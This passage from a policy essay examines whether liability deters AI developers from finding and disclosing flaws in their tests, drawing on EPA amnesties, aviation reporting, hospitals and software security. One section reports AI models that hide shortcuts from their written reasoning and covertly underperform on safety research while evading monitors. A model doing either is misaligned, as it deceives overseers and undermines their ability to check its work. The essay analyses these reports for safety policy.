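| Outsiders can run the test | Somebody publishes, whatever the developers want |

The last row fits the published record, which includes many flaws found in public programming tests. A duty would probably most discourage developers from looking for flaws in private tests of dangerous abilities, where missing one would also matter most.

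### The toxic-substances amnesty

Some of the best evidence on whether penalties keep findings hidden comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Federal law requires companies to immediately report any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. By 1991 the EPA believed some companies were wrongly explaining away worrying studies. Companies complained that the high penalties discouraged them from reviewing their old files.

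The agency responded with a one-time offer, set out in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991):

- A company that joined had to search its files for unreported studies.
- It paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other.
- No company paid more than $1 million in total, so after 167 of the cheaper studies any further ones were free.
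- EPA gave up its other penalties for reporting those studies late. It could still pursue a company over a study that it had wrongly decided not to submit.

In an amendment that April (archived in EPA, 2015), the agency urged companies to submit studies as they found them. It also warned that it would look unfavourably on requests for extra time from companies that had submitted nothing by late November.

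Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies under this programme. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, EPA has received over 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, so the programme may account for about half of them.

That is strong evidence that companies had been holding back a lot of information. It is weaker evidence about whether they had stopped looking, because the studies already existed. Nobody knows how many new studies companies had decided not to run. It is also hard to separate the effect of the low price from the effect of EPA's promise to pursue companies that stayed out. The agreement settled only the agency's own claims, so an injured person could still sue, a risk that many companies evidently accepted.

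EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a smaller case that does involve searching. The computer maker Hewlett-Packard had failed to notify the agency about a new chemical. In the settlement, it agreed to audit its other facilities in return for a $600,000 limit on the resulting penalties. The penalties reached that limit, and the company submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which EPA thought would otherwise have led to a million-dollar case.

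That audit also found many missing export notices, a violation for which EPA's penalty policy had a gap. After EPA closed the gap, the chemical industry's trade association asked for a joint effort in which companies admitted more than 10,000 violations. The companies came forward after penalties had become more likely. A limit on penalties seems to work best when companies expect to pay more without it.

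In another campaign, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities for missing reports on nitrate compounds. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* lists total penalties of just over $1.4 million, or about $2,400 per company, and a rise in the share of required reports submitted from 60% to 98%. EPA chose both cases as examples of its achievements, so they probably look better than its average case.

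### Pilots, hospitals and software

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the usual model for protected reporting. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

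The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will admit mistakes to a neutral body when reporting does them little harm and may protect them. The total doesn't show how many mistakes they leave out, and NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude also tends to find out without paying for a search, so the system is weak evidence of whether protection would make a developer spend $0.2 million looking for flaws.

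Hospitals provide a less encouraging example. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers identified cases of harm from medical records, then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems had recorded them. The systems had captured only about 14%. Staff hadn't considered most of the missing events reportable. Many hospitals had some legal protection for reviewing incidents, so protection evidently isn't enough unless staff also know what to report. An AI rule that refers to "serious evaluation flaws" without defining them could fail in the same way.

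Some evidence contradicts the fear that admitting mistakes leads to many more lawsuits. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. The hospital could also identify and pay the patients it had harmed, while an AI developer rarely knows who its model has harmed. Even so, the study makes the Baycol case look less typical.

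Software security has the most experience with outsiders who publish flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under this deadline, and vendors fixed 351 (93%).

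These figures are good evidence that companies respond to publication, although Project Zero is unusually skilled and famous. They don't show that vendors looked harder for flaws themselves, but they suggest that a system can work reasonably well even if some companies would prefer not to know about flaws, provided that outsiders can examine the product. Project Zero can take apart a copy of a web browser without asking anyone, but an outside researcher can't do that with a model on a developer's servers.

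### What AI developers have disclosed about themselves

Two recent reports count against the simplest version of the theory, in which no developer would reveal its own failures without immunity.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning was accidentally penalized for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it more honest than it was.

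*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

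The OpenAI report could matter in a later negligence case. If a model does worse when work looks like safety research, it might also do worse on a hacking test that looks like a safety test. OpenAI didn't report this effect on hacking tests, but since November it has known enough that it would be sensible to check for it. Publishing the report strengthened a future claimant's case against OpenAI, and it gave any other developer that follows the research the same reason to check.

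These disclosures don't show that liability has no effect. Neither company admitted to an injury, and each report helped show that the company investigates its own models, which is good for its reputation. When the reports appeared, Californian and European rules already required the largest developers to publish or report some of their safety work. Outsiders also see only the failures that companies disclose, so they can't tell how many were withheld.

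### Lawsuits and signs of silence

The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to using a developer's published tests as evidence of flaws in its earlier ones. The August 2025 complaint contrasts the single-prompt tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4o with the longer conversations it used to test GPT-5. OpenAI had published results showing that GPT-4o did much worse in the longer conversations.

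That comparison can help the family show what a better test would have found. It can't easily prove what OpenAI knew at the time, because the company published the results months after Adam Raine's death. Unfortunately, a cautious lawyer could still conclude that the family would have had less to quote if OpenAI had tested only the new model or hadn't published the comparison.

Allegations that a technology company changed its research because of legal risk are clearer in social media and virtual reality. In September 2025 current and former employees of Meta told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on the safety of young users. They said the restrictions followed a 2021 leak of internal studies, which had led to hearings and lawsuits. Meta denied suppressing research and pointed to nearly 180 studies it had approved since the start of 2022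 on subjects including youth safety. If the employees are right, lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but bad publicity may have contributed too. The internal studies were also leaked, which is quite different from a company choosing to publish a finding.

AI developers became less open for a while. Stanford researchers score them from 0 to 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so a harder test may explain some of the fall. Competition and haste are at least as plausible explanations as fear of lawsuits. Several companies released models in 2025 with late or missing safety reports, but delaying a report is an odd way to avoid liability if the company still runs the tests and keeps the results.

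There is fairly good evidence, mainly from the EPA amnesty, that penalties lead companies to hide what they find. The evidence that penalties stop companies from looking is much weaker, partly because nobody can count the tests companies never ran.

### Four remedies

The model shows how different remedies would change a developer's choice. The table is based on three assumptions. Reporting a flaw costs the developer $1 million in lost sales and regulatory attention. With a credit for disclosure, the developer instead makes a net gain of $0.5 million for each flaw it reports. A developer that breaks a duty to test has a 25% chance of paying a $1 million fine. As before, p is the chance that a claim for failing to look succeeds.

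| Remedy | Average cost of looking | Average cost of ignorance | Looking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0.5 million | $1.5 million × p | 33% |
| Mandatory reporting | $0.8 million | $1.5 million × p | 53% |
| Credit for disclosure | $0.35 million | $1.5 million × p | 23% |
| Duty to test | $0.5 million | $0.25 million + $1.5 million × p | 17% |
| Duty to test and mandatory reporting | $0.8 million | $0.25 million + $1.5 million × p | 37% |

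Mandatory reporting on its own makes things worse, because it adds a cost only for companies that look. With a duty to test as well, p needs to be only slightly higher than under liability alone for looking to pay, and other developers and the public learn what the company found. This is what Polinsky and Shavell's point about controlling how much companies investigate means in practice. If the chance of a fine were 60% instead of 25%, looking would pay under both duties once p was above 13%.

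A developer can easily satisfy a duty to test with a poor test, so somebody has to check the work. Outside evaluators could do this, but it matters who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

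This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But smoke is easier to measure than hacking ability, and many people can do it. AI evaluators are scarce, and some depend on developers for access to models. A regulator could still copy the main features by assigning evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team repeat some tests.

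Credit for disclosure works best as an addition to these duties. In the model, a company with no risk of liability in court would look for flaws only if the credit, minus the cost of reporting, exceeded $1.67 million per flaw, which is more than the fix costs. A smaller credit can still persuade a company to report a flaw it has already found. EPA now has a permanent policy of giving such credit. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid most of the penalty. In the 2022 fiscal year, EPA received 601 disclosures or audit agreements covering 942 facilities. These figures show that companies use the policy, but not how many violations they would have found or reported without it.

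For AI, a regulator could begin with a one-time amnesty. Developers would have perhaps 90 days to report known flaws in any test that their release decisions depend on, in return for a low, capped penalty. After that, the full penalties would apply. The cap should cover only what a company owes the regulator, as it did in 1991, so that injured people can still claim damages. After the amnesty, the credit for reporting a flaw should shrink with each week after the developer discovers it, so that a developer that hid a flaw for six months gets much less than one that reported it in the first week.
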